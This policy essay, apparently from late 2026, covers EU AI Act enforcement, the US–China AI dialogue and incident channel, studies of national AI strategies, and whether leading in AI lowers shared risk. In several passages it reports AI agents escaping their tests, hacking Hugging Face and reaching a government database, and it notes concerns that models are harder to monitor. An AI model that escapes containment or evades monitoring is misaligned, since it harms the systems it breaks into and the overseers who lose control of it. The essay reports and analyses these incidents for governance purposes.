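Before it had formal powers, the AI Office relied on voluntary cooperation, which was sometimes limited. In March 2026, an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). That spring, the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU would ensure it got access if needed once its formal powers began in August. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to a new model.

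The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission lists loss of control and weapons of mass destruction among the risks that developers must address. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

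The AI Office then concentrated on the summer's escapes. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how easily people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

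By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern losing control of a model, and the Commission can fine the companies answering them.

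No fine has followed so far. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The hardest legal problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents are outside the Commission's authority. Officials could answer that the duty to assess systemic risk includes risks that arise from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources said that the escapes might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts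 Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship. If that model was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI may find it harder to invoke the exemption.

If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover a model until it goes on sale in Europe, which leaves out the period when its developer is still testing it. This gap is tolerable for misuse, since most criminals cannot use a model before its release. It is serious for loss of control, because a model can escape from a laboratory in California without ever being sold in Europe.

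The AI Office is also short of staff. Soares reports that it has 145 people, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more if the 2027 budget allows. The AI Office can compel developers to answer, while Britain's institute relies on their cooperation, but the Office has far fewer people than the institute to check what developers say.

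Regulators can also receive information late. *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Phase* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post". According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about timing.

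### Is the EU trading safety for growth?

More than a hundred civil society organisations criticised the wider Omnibus package of digital reforms, which also touched privacy law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Critics could also cite the Commission's announcement in February 2025 that it would drop a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case and claim damages. Liability can make companies bear losses that would otherwise fall on others, so dropping the directive has some bearing on catastrophic risk too, although no court could compensate the victims of the worst disasters.

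The criticism is fair for everyday harms, since an applicant whom a faulty system rejects for a loan in early 2027 will lack protection that the original Act had promised. It is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. European executives asked the Commission to pause both sets of rules, but it postponed only the set that covers uses such as lending. Officials had a convenient opportunity to weaken the duties on frontier models and did not take it. That decision is better evidence of their priorities than the aims stated in any preamble.

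A more cynical explanation is that these duties place little burden on Europe. The high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, whereas almost all the companies above the systemic-risk threshold are American. A government that gains little from faster frontier development can more easily take the danger seriously. This doesn't make the duties less useful, but it suggests they could come under pressure if the gigafactories produce a leading European AI company.

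The pressure currently comes from Washington. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. After four months, the Commission has asked pointed questions but penalised nobody. Such cases usually take much longer, so it is too early to call the duties ineffective.

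Another group of critics argues that the rules slow Europe down without making anyone safer, because the danger arises in American and Chinese laboratories. The claim that the rules slow Europe down is weak for those on systemic risk. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, signed the Code, and most European companies will never train a model near the threshold. Draghi blamed much of Europe's lag on scarce capital, expensive energy and a fragmented market. The claim fits the high-risk rules better, which the EU postponed.

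The EU's AI Act gives European officials only limited influence over dangers that arise outside Europe. It applies to any company that sells its models in the EU, wherever the company is based, so officials have leverage over an American developer that wants European customers. Once such a company has built better tests and safeguards for Europe, it will probably use them elsewhere, since it makes little sense to train a separate, less safe model for everyone else. But officials have much less leverage if the company releases a model late in Europe or keeps it for internal use, and a Chinese developer with few European customers has little reason to comply.

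In an open letter that Uuk summarises, a group of researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They also want the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market. These measures would help with companies that sell in Europe, but not with models that are never offered there.

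The Commission seems to accept that its own law is not enough. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk also summarises, the Commission has warned that fierce competition is leading developers to release powerful models without sufficient safety testing, and it is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. EU officials hope this makes a deal more likely, but von der Leyen expects one to take time.

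## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have so far agreed on very little about AI. In 2024 they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI-related incidents. Neither commitment obliges anyone to slow down or lets either side check what the other is doing. The next session of the dialogue was due in November, but there seems to be no public report of a separate session that month.

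### Talks before September 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first formal dialogue but issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

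The two presidents made a little more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, so the main development was China's agreement.

Neither country gave up much in the nuclear statement, which leaves "human control" undefined. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but based on the system's false report. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, so each has to trust the other to keep its promise.

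AI remained a minor subject between the two countries after Trump returned to office. At Busan in October 2025, by China's account, Xi listed it among several fields in which they could cooperate. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, both governments were considering regular talks on AI risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Mitchell (2026). In *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026), Chatham House expected officials to seek a communication channel without addressing the underlying competition. At the summit, the leaders discussed AI only lightly, and neither side's readout explicitly mentioned technology competition, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

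News of a planned dialogue came in July. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators were suspicious of it. They thought that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

### The Washington summit

The dialogue began a few days before the leaders announced it. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That is why both governments later wrote of the "next" exchange. The dialogue therefore started among officials who manage tariffs, under a trade truce that the leaders extended by only two months.

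Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out made agreement easier, but chips are one of the few things the United States could offer in return for Chinese limits on AI development.

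Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on 24 September. Hours earlier, Trump had written that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Earlier that month he had called fears about AI a hoax.

The Chinese readout, quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), gives a different impression. In it, Xi proposes that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and insists on human control, so the readout briefly mentions both misuse and loss of control. Trump replies that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation.

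Those are unlikely to be Trump's own words. He had just told the United Nations that the technology was now called super intelligence, and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contains almost the same phrase about the future of humanity. The White House had not published its own readout for comparison by the next morning.

Both governments then published lists of the summit's achievements. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the list's three sentences on the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

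| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
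| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Included | Absent |
| Dangers named | None | None |

The two governments' sentences match so closely that negotiators presumably agreed on the wording before each government inserted its own term for the technology. The difference in terms matters little because the American one covers all AI.

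Neither list mentions misuse or loss of control, though the Chinese readout had mentioned both two days earlier. Neither defines an incident, names the officials who will take part, or refers to the pace of development. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list.

Within days, each government also said how the dialogue should relate to global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The United States seems to want bilateral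 talks instead of global rules, while China wants both.

### Did the November round take place?

There is little public evidence of a November round. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

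A month later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations at a technical level, but "we don't have anything to announce on it" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Bessent was more optimistic in a speech in New York the same day. He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow AI development.

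On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained.

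Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control. It includes no reply from Trump on AI and does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, because it would also cover conventional war. But the evidence for it is much weaker. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) cites only Bessent for the agreement, and Xinhua's account does not include it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control",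 since it covers an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds.

Whether any of this counts as the November round depends on what the two governments meant by an "exchange". The Korea Times took this to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, in which case the exchange happened on schedule. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), took it to mean a separate dialogue on AI. Officials may have held such a dialogue without announcing it, and Rubio's remark suggests at least some contact, but neither government seems to have published a date, a list of participants or a result.

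### What an incident channel can do

If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess whether it was a crime, an accident or the start of an attack. If they guessed wrong, they might retaliate. American officials could call to tell them that the agent had escaped during a test, which accounts it was using and how to block it. The call would limit the damage and make a military response less likely.

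This case is realistic, given that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and reached an Australian government database. Rivals that don't trust each other may still accept such a channel, because neither wants to start a war over a misunderstanding. Before the May summit, NCAFP (2026), a report by an American working group on relations with China, argued more generally that more channels could help protect the relationship from unintended escalation.

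Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the plan to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of certain accidents, such as an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Separate treaties, starting in 1972, limited their missiles, and each country used satellites to count the other's launchers.

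The American and Chinese governments have agreed on something like the hotline, but have published no equivalent of the 1971 list. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which AI incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not make clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

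Even a well-run channel would work only if governments knew about accidents and were willing to disclose them. No general federal rule requires American developers to report an escaped model to the government, and under the White House accord of September 2026 the auditors' findings go to company boards. Bessent might therefore be unable to warn Beijing about an accident because he had not heard of it himself. A government that does know may prefer to keep quiet, because a warning would reveal what its models can do and that a developer lost control of one.

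The government receiving a warning would have no way to check whether it was true. A state that had deliberately attacked a power company could blame a runaway agent.

The channel also does nothing to prevent accidents, limit how capable a model may become, or let either side verify the other's safeguards. Most of its value is in stopping an accident from turning into a conflict, which is a different danger from a permanent loss of control. Prompt communication would not help much if a model could resist every attempt to shut it down.

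The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could do more to prevent accidents, if it happens. A Chinese laboratory that learned a better test for deception could catch a dangerous model before using it, which would make Americans safer. But testing methods can also reveal how to attack a system. Trump's June order classified the government's benchmark for hacking ability, so American officials probably could not share one of their most relevant tests.

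### A first step or an empty one?

Those who consider the September agreement important mostly point to the institutions it might create. Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI channel mattered more in the long term than the extended tariff truce. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy alone. Wang was also referring to the two militaries' separate agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

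Sceptics can point out that neither side gave up much. The same Associated Press report found no major breakthroughs on the countries' fundamental differences. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that the new American curbs on AI chips would test the détente. On 20 November, moments after praising the agreement on military AI, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

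The sceptics are right that each commitment so far has required little of either government, and neither has visibly changed how it develops AI because of one. Such agreements can still be useful. The nuclear hotline also required little, and two governments that have never reported an accident to each other are unlikely to start by inspecting each other's data centres.

The record since 2023 is a stronger reason for doubt. The Geneva talks also looked like a first step, and the next official dialogue came 28 months later, under another president. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the channel more credible there, without either side giving up any competitive advantage, by publishing a definition of an incident and naming an office in each country to take the calls.

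## What do systematic studies of the documents find?

Researchers use content analysis to try to avoid picking out only the passages that suit an argument. They apply the same procedure to every document in a large set. Their studies show that most governments with a national AI strategy want to lead in AI. They show much less about catastrophic risk, partly because most of the researchers did not look for it. No study appears to directly measure how governments weigh winning against a shared catastrophe.

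### How researchers measure emphasis

The simplest method is to count words, which is quick and which anyone can repeat, but it ignores meaning. In Trump's Genesis Mission order, "risk" appears only in the phrase "risk-based", and Mario Draghi used "an existential challenge" to describe Europe's struggle to compete. Counting "risk" and "existential" as signs of worry about AI's dangers would misclassify both. A search for "super intelligence" in recent American documents would produce similar errors.

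In hand coding, people read each passage and assign it to categories that a codebook defines. This takes meaning into account, but two careful coders can still disagree. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, quote a Belgian warning that "we are at risk of falling behind". One coder might file this under risk because it uses the word and describes a loss, while another might file it under competition because the loss is to other countries. The codebook has to settle such cases in advance, for instance by reserving "risk" for harm that AI causes, because otherwise a government worried only about falling behind could appear cautious about AI.

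Researchers often have two people code the same passages and check how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when a category is rare, as catastrophic risk usually is. Suppose two coders read 100 passages, each marks ten as being about catastrophe, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Both marked only five of the same passages, and two coders who each marked ten at random would agree on about 82 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.44 in this example, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

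A topic model is software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "chip", "power" and "data centre". The researcher then decides what each group is about. Topic models can reveal unexpected themes, but they tend to miss subjects that take up only one paragraph of a long document. Researchers at George Mason University ran a topic model on AI plans from 38 countries and got five topics, one of which, data and governance, appeared in 30 countries' documents. With so few topics, a rare subject such as loss of control would probably be grouped into a broader one. Topic models also need plenty of similar text. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, considered using one on African governments' statements about AI, but judged the statements too few and too varied in kind, length and language.

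Language models can now do the coding as well. Given a codebook and a document, a model returns a score for each category. This makes it practical to cover hundreds of texts, but a model that misapplies a category may repeat the mistake in all of them. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a project with MIT researchers to classify more than 950 governance documents. The project team first compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

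The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the language models sometimes marked a document as covering a topic when it merely contained governance language. They also misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the Initiative rejected its own finding that this was among the most covered risks. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone would still have to check their classifications.

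### Leadership, ethics and fear in national strategies

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, a May 2026 article for LSE Business Review, scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then sorted the countries into four groups with similar scores:

- The largest group gives more weight to ethics and regulation. It includes France, Germany, Canada and Saudi Arabia.
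- A growth-oriented group includes the United States, Britain, Bangladesh and Brazil.
- A third group stresses the economy and public services. China is in it, with India, Japan and Estonia.
- The fourth group, which includes Finland and the United Arab Emirates, touches only lightly on all eight themes.

Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the contrast between American, European and Chinese models is a poor guide to what governments emphasise. Their conclusion is convincing for the themes they chose, but those themes do not include safety or rivalry. A paragraph about losing control of AI would raise a country's score for ethics or regulation, if any, and a promise to beat China would probably count as growth or innovation. Two countries could therefore be placed in the same group while holding opposite views on whether to race.

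The group that includes the United States also has "Climate + Data" in its label, although the AI Action Plan called for removing climate change from a federal framework on AI risks. A label need not fit every member of a group, but the mismatch illustrates a general problem with measuring how much text covers a subject, because the amount doesn't show what position the drafters took. A government that spent a page dismissing fears of catastrophe might score higher on catastrophic risk than one that accepted them in a sentence.

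Hand coding gives a better idea of how common the competitive aim is. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies and found that 59 (80%) included the goal of becoming an AI leader. Ethical use of AI was a principle in 68. Only 23 included human rights among their goals, and 15 included national security.

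The figure for leadership overstates rivalry because the category is broad. It includes regional ambitions, such as Kenya's aim to become Africa's leading AI hub, and has subcategories for responsible development and international cooperation. Few of those 59 governments can expect to overtake the United States, and many probably just want to benefit from AI.

Faveri and Bhasin's codebook has several entries on safety, such as "Safe and Responsible AI", but none on catastrophe or loss of control. They built it from patterns they noticed while reading the strategies, so the subject may have rarely come up, or they may have treated it as part of safety. Another likely reason is that governments published 51 of the 74 strategies before 2023, and ministers seldom discussed catastrophic risk then.

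Bucher and colleagues address more directly which losses governments fear. They read 22 European strategies from 2017 to 2020 and found that drafters repeatedly paired fear with hope to create urgency. Finnish drafters raised the threat of mass unemployment, Dutch ones wrote about privacy, and Belgian ones described recruiting software that favoured men. Czech drafters worried about a "global race for technological dominance". In this account, fear of AI's harms and fear of falling behind both serve to persuade readers that the country must act now. The fears that Bucher and colleagues report do not include mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

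They checked their reading with sentiment software, which rates words as positive or negative. It rated the Austrian and Icelandic strategies as more negative than most. The software is little help in comparing the two aims, however, because it would count both a sentence about losing a race and a sentence about a deadly pandemic as negative.

Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* has perhaps the most suitable method for measuring emphasis, because it treats emphasis as a matter of proportion. It uses language models to identify the frames in each strategy, where a frame combines a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. It then calculates how each government divides its emphasis among these frames, and people check the results. A strategy might, for instance, turn out to be 60% about building capacity, 30% about dependence on foreign suppliers and 10% about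 danger.

The study covers strategies that 86 countries published between 2017 and 2026. In the preliminary results, capacity-building is the most common emphasis, while worries about sovereignty and foreign dependence are concentrated in lower-income countries and middle powers. Zhumadilov does not report a frame about catastrophe, but one could still emerge because the method derives frames from the texts instead of starting with a fixed list.

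Iluobe and Selvan did look for something close to catastrophic risk. They separated "proximate" dangers, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones, which include extreme concentrations of power and advanced AI that pursues goals at odds with human welfare. They read the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and other public statements. All 14 strategies put high emphasis on development, and six put low emphasis on safety. Where governments discussed safety, they wrote overwhelmingly about proximate dangers, so even the high safety scores, for Nigeria and Morocco, are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. The pattern resembles the UN talks, where developing countries put access to AI first.

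Older studies mostly addressed other questions. One by CSET covered the press rather than national strategies, searching more than 4,000 news articles from 2012 to 2019 for language that presented AI as a race or a battle. The number of articles containing such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, so a raw count would have been misleading. CSET also recorded whether each writer used the idea to call for action, used it to explain events, or criticised it, which is a good safeguard against mistaking critics of a race for supporters.

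In *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, Ulnicane (2022) searched AI policy documents for the two aims named in the title. Both were common, and the drafters did not discuss whether they were compatible. Societal challenges are problems such as disease and climate change that AI is supposed to help solve, so the two aims barely cover disasters that AI might cause. Bareis and Katzenbach analysed how the arguments in 14 documents were structured, but did not measure how much space each subject took up.

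Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, assessed 34 strategies with a checklist. "Risks" was one of six items under AI governance, alongside intellectual property and interoperability. On such a checklist, a strategy gets the same mark for one sentence about faulty software as for ten pages about engineered pandemics. China was in the top group for governance, whose members all covered risks, yet Denford and colleagues describe it as largely focused on the promise of AI.

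### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

One study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), has figures on both racing and catastrophic dangers, though only for the United States. It covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, mostly laws, bills and agency texts. It uses the MIT project's classifications, in which a language model had checked each document for 24 kinds of risk. The model also recorded whether the drafters mentioned a risk briefly or set out detailed measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

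| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |

American drafters wrote about misuse roughly three times as often as about AI with goals of its own, and they set out detailed measures against it almost five times as often. This fits the main White House texts of 2025 and early 2026, which cover weapons and hackers but not a model that escapes its developer's control. However, the misuse category is broad and includes cyberattacks far too small to be catastrophes.

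The figure for competition is harder to believe. The category is meant to cover racing only as a danger that pushes companies or states to release unsafe systems. If more than a third of federal documents made that point, it would be surprising that the AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", did not. The language model probably also counted documents whose drafters only mentioned competition with China, or even called for more of it. This is a guess, because Hung and colleagues do not list the passages behind the number, but it fits the model's known tendency to over-credit documents.

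Such errors matter most for rare subjects. Suppose only 18 of the documents really mention AI pursuing its own goals, and the model wrongly flags 3% of the other 666. Those 20 errors would bring the total to the reported 38 and make up more than half of it. The same error rate would add only about 13 documents to the figure for competition.

Hung and colleagues' study also does not measure leadership as a goal, and its categories do not record whether a harm would cross borders. None of the studies here codes the same documents for both the aim of beating rivals and the aim of preventing catastrophes that many countries would share, and then records which aim takes priority when they conflict.

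| Study | Material | Method | Did it measure catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 national strategies | Text-based scores on eight themes | No, only ethics and regulation |
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national strategies | Hand coding | No, only safety and ethics in general |
| Bucher and colleagues | 22 European strategies | Hand coding and sentiment software | No, only fear in general |
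| Zhumadilov | Strategies of 86 countries | Language models and human checks | Not in the preliminary results |
| Iluobe and Selvan | 14 African strategies and 35 statements | Hand coding | Partly, among structural dangers |
| Hung and colleagues | 684 US federal documents | Language model | Partly, in categories that also include lesser harms |
| Denford and colleagues | 34 national strategies | Checklist | No, only whether risks came up |
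| Ulnicane | AI policy documents | Reading for two frames | No |
| Bareis and Katzenbach | 14 documents from four countries | Interpretive reading | No |
| CSET | More than 4,000 news articles | Search for race language | No |

### Length, translation and genre

The strategies that Bucher and colleagues read run from 12 to 136 pages. A study that records only whether a subject is present gives longer documents many more chances to include it. If a study measures the subject's share of the text, one page on loss of control makes up 8% of the shortest strategy and less than 1% of the longest. Both approaches are defensible, but they can rank the same two governments in opposite orders.

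Translation can also change the results. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies because they were not in English, and a government that writes only in its own language may have different priorities. Bucher and colleagues used online translation tools for four countries. They caught one clear error, in the Cypriot strategy, where the software translated "artificial intelligence" correctly but left its abbreviation as "TN". A translator's choice between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese *anquan* is much harder to notice than that and could change how a coder classifies the passage.

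The genre of the documents may affect a study's findings even more than their language does. Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan to represent the United States, but they say the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map. In Iluobe and Selvan's study, Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low.

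Military competition is especially easy to miss, because governments often deal with it in separate documents. Denford and colleagues found that none of the 34 strategies named defence as an industry for AI to support, although some listed it among public services. They doubted that this reflected real priorities, having earlier estimated that the Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of US federal AI spending in 2022. Hung and colleagues, whose sample includes bills and agency texts, found national security in 415 of 684 documents, more than any other sector. Studies limited to national strategies therefore probably understate how much governments care about a military lead.

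### Words and measures

Most of these methods give an aspirational sentence the same weight as a binding rule. Hung and colleagues warn that their count treats a narrow document the same as a major executive action. For example, part of a flood forecasting bill that mentions AI as a possible research priority for a hydrology fellowship counts as much as an order on frontier models. Their sample also includes bills that never became law.

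Some researchers have tried to correct for this. The Stimson Center compared 54 national strategies by "policy depth", which includes the institutions and money that governments commit as well as the issues they cover. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) uses OECD data to check whether governments' policy instruments match their stated objectives. Both studies are about AI policy in general, but researchers could use the same approach to test whether governments that warn of catastrophe act to prevent it.

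*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, applies a stricter test, scoring 21 laws, frameworks and other governance instruments on eight areas of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for substantive rules with enforcement. Of the 168 instrument-risk pairs, 58% scored 0, 30% had only a mention, 10% had substantive provisions without enforcement, and 2%, or three or four pairs, had both provisions and enforcement. Not every instrument needs to cover every risk, so some of the zeros are harmless. The scores also don't measure how well a rule is drafted, so even the top 2% may include rules that achieve little.

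## Does leading in AI reduce the shared risk or increase it?

Studies that compare how much governments write about winning in AI and about its dangers treat the two as competing subjects. Several governments would object that they intend to keep people safe by leading. If leading does make people safer, a strategy that is mostly about winning could still be good for the rest of the world.

A lead probably helps against misuse, because even a few months' warning lets banks and hospitals repair their software. It is much less likely to prevent loss of control, because the United States would need a longer lead than it seems to have and a government willing to give that lead up.

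### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

Governments expect the leader in AI to set the standards that others follow, to be able to be cautious because nobody is close behind, and to be able to keep dangerous capabilities from its rivals. Biden's officials wrote in 2024 that losing the technological edge would erode safety worldwide, and Matt Clifford told British ministers that the makers of AI would decide how to approach its safety. Trump's Action Plan relies on standards and export controls.

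The fullest explanation of how a lead in AI could let a country be cautious comes from outside government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could give up part of its lead to make AI safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Suppose a country is twelve months ahead and its developers finish a model in January that they don't fully understand. They can study it until the following January before a rival has anything as good. If the country is only three months ahead, they have until April.

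For a lead to reduce the risk of losing control in this way, at least three things must be true:

1. The lead is long enough for useful safety work.
2. The government will spend it on safety instead of trying to get further ahead.
3. Rivals do not speed up in response.

Official texts argue at length that a lead is worth having, but they mostly assume these premises. Biden's officials came closest to arguing for the second, since their memorandum told a government institute to test frontier models, though only with the developers' cooperation. Neither the memorandum nor the Action Plan estimates how long the American lead is or considers whether trying to extend it might lead China to move faster.

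The claim about standards is easier to check and looks weak. The EU trails at the frontier, but American companies must follow its binding rules on frontier models if they want European customers. US officials, whose country leads, oppose the kind of international governance that might spread American safety standards. China's influence has kept growing through cheap models and its position among open-source developers, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication.

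### How long is the American lead?

A lead in AI may need to be at least a year long to reduce the shared risk. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* includes a plan, called "burn the lead", for a government that has no strong international agreement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would perform most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people.) The United States would build such a lead, develop the most capable AGI it could still control, and then use up the lead on automated alignment research. The plan also involves sabotaging projects that don't cooperate, such as Chinese ones, so it would almost certainly change how rivals behave.

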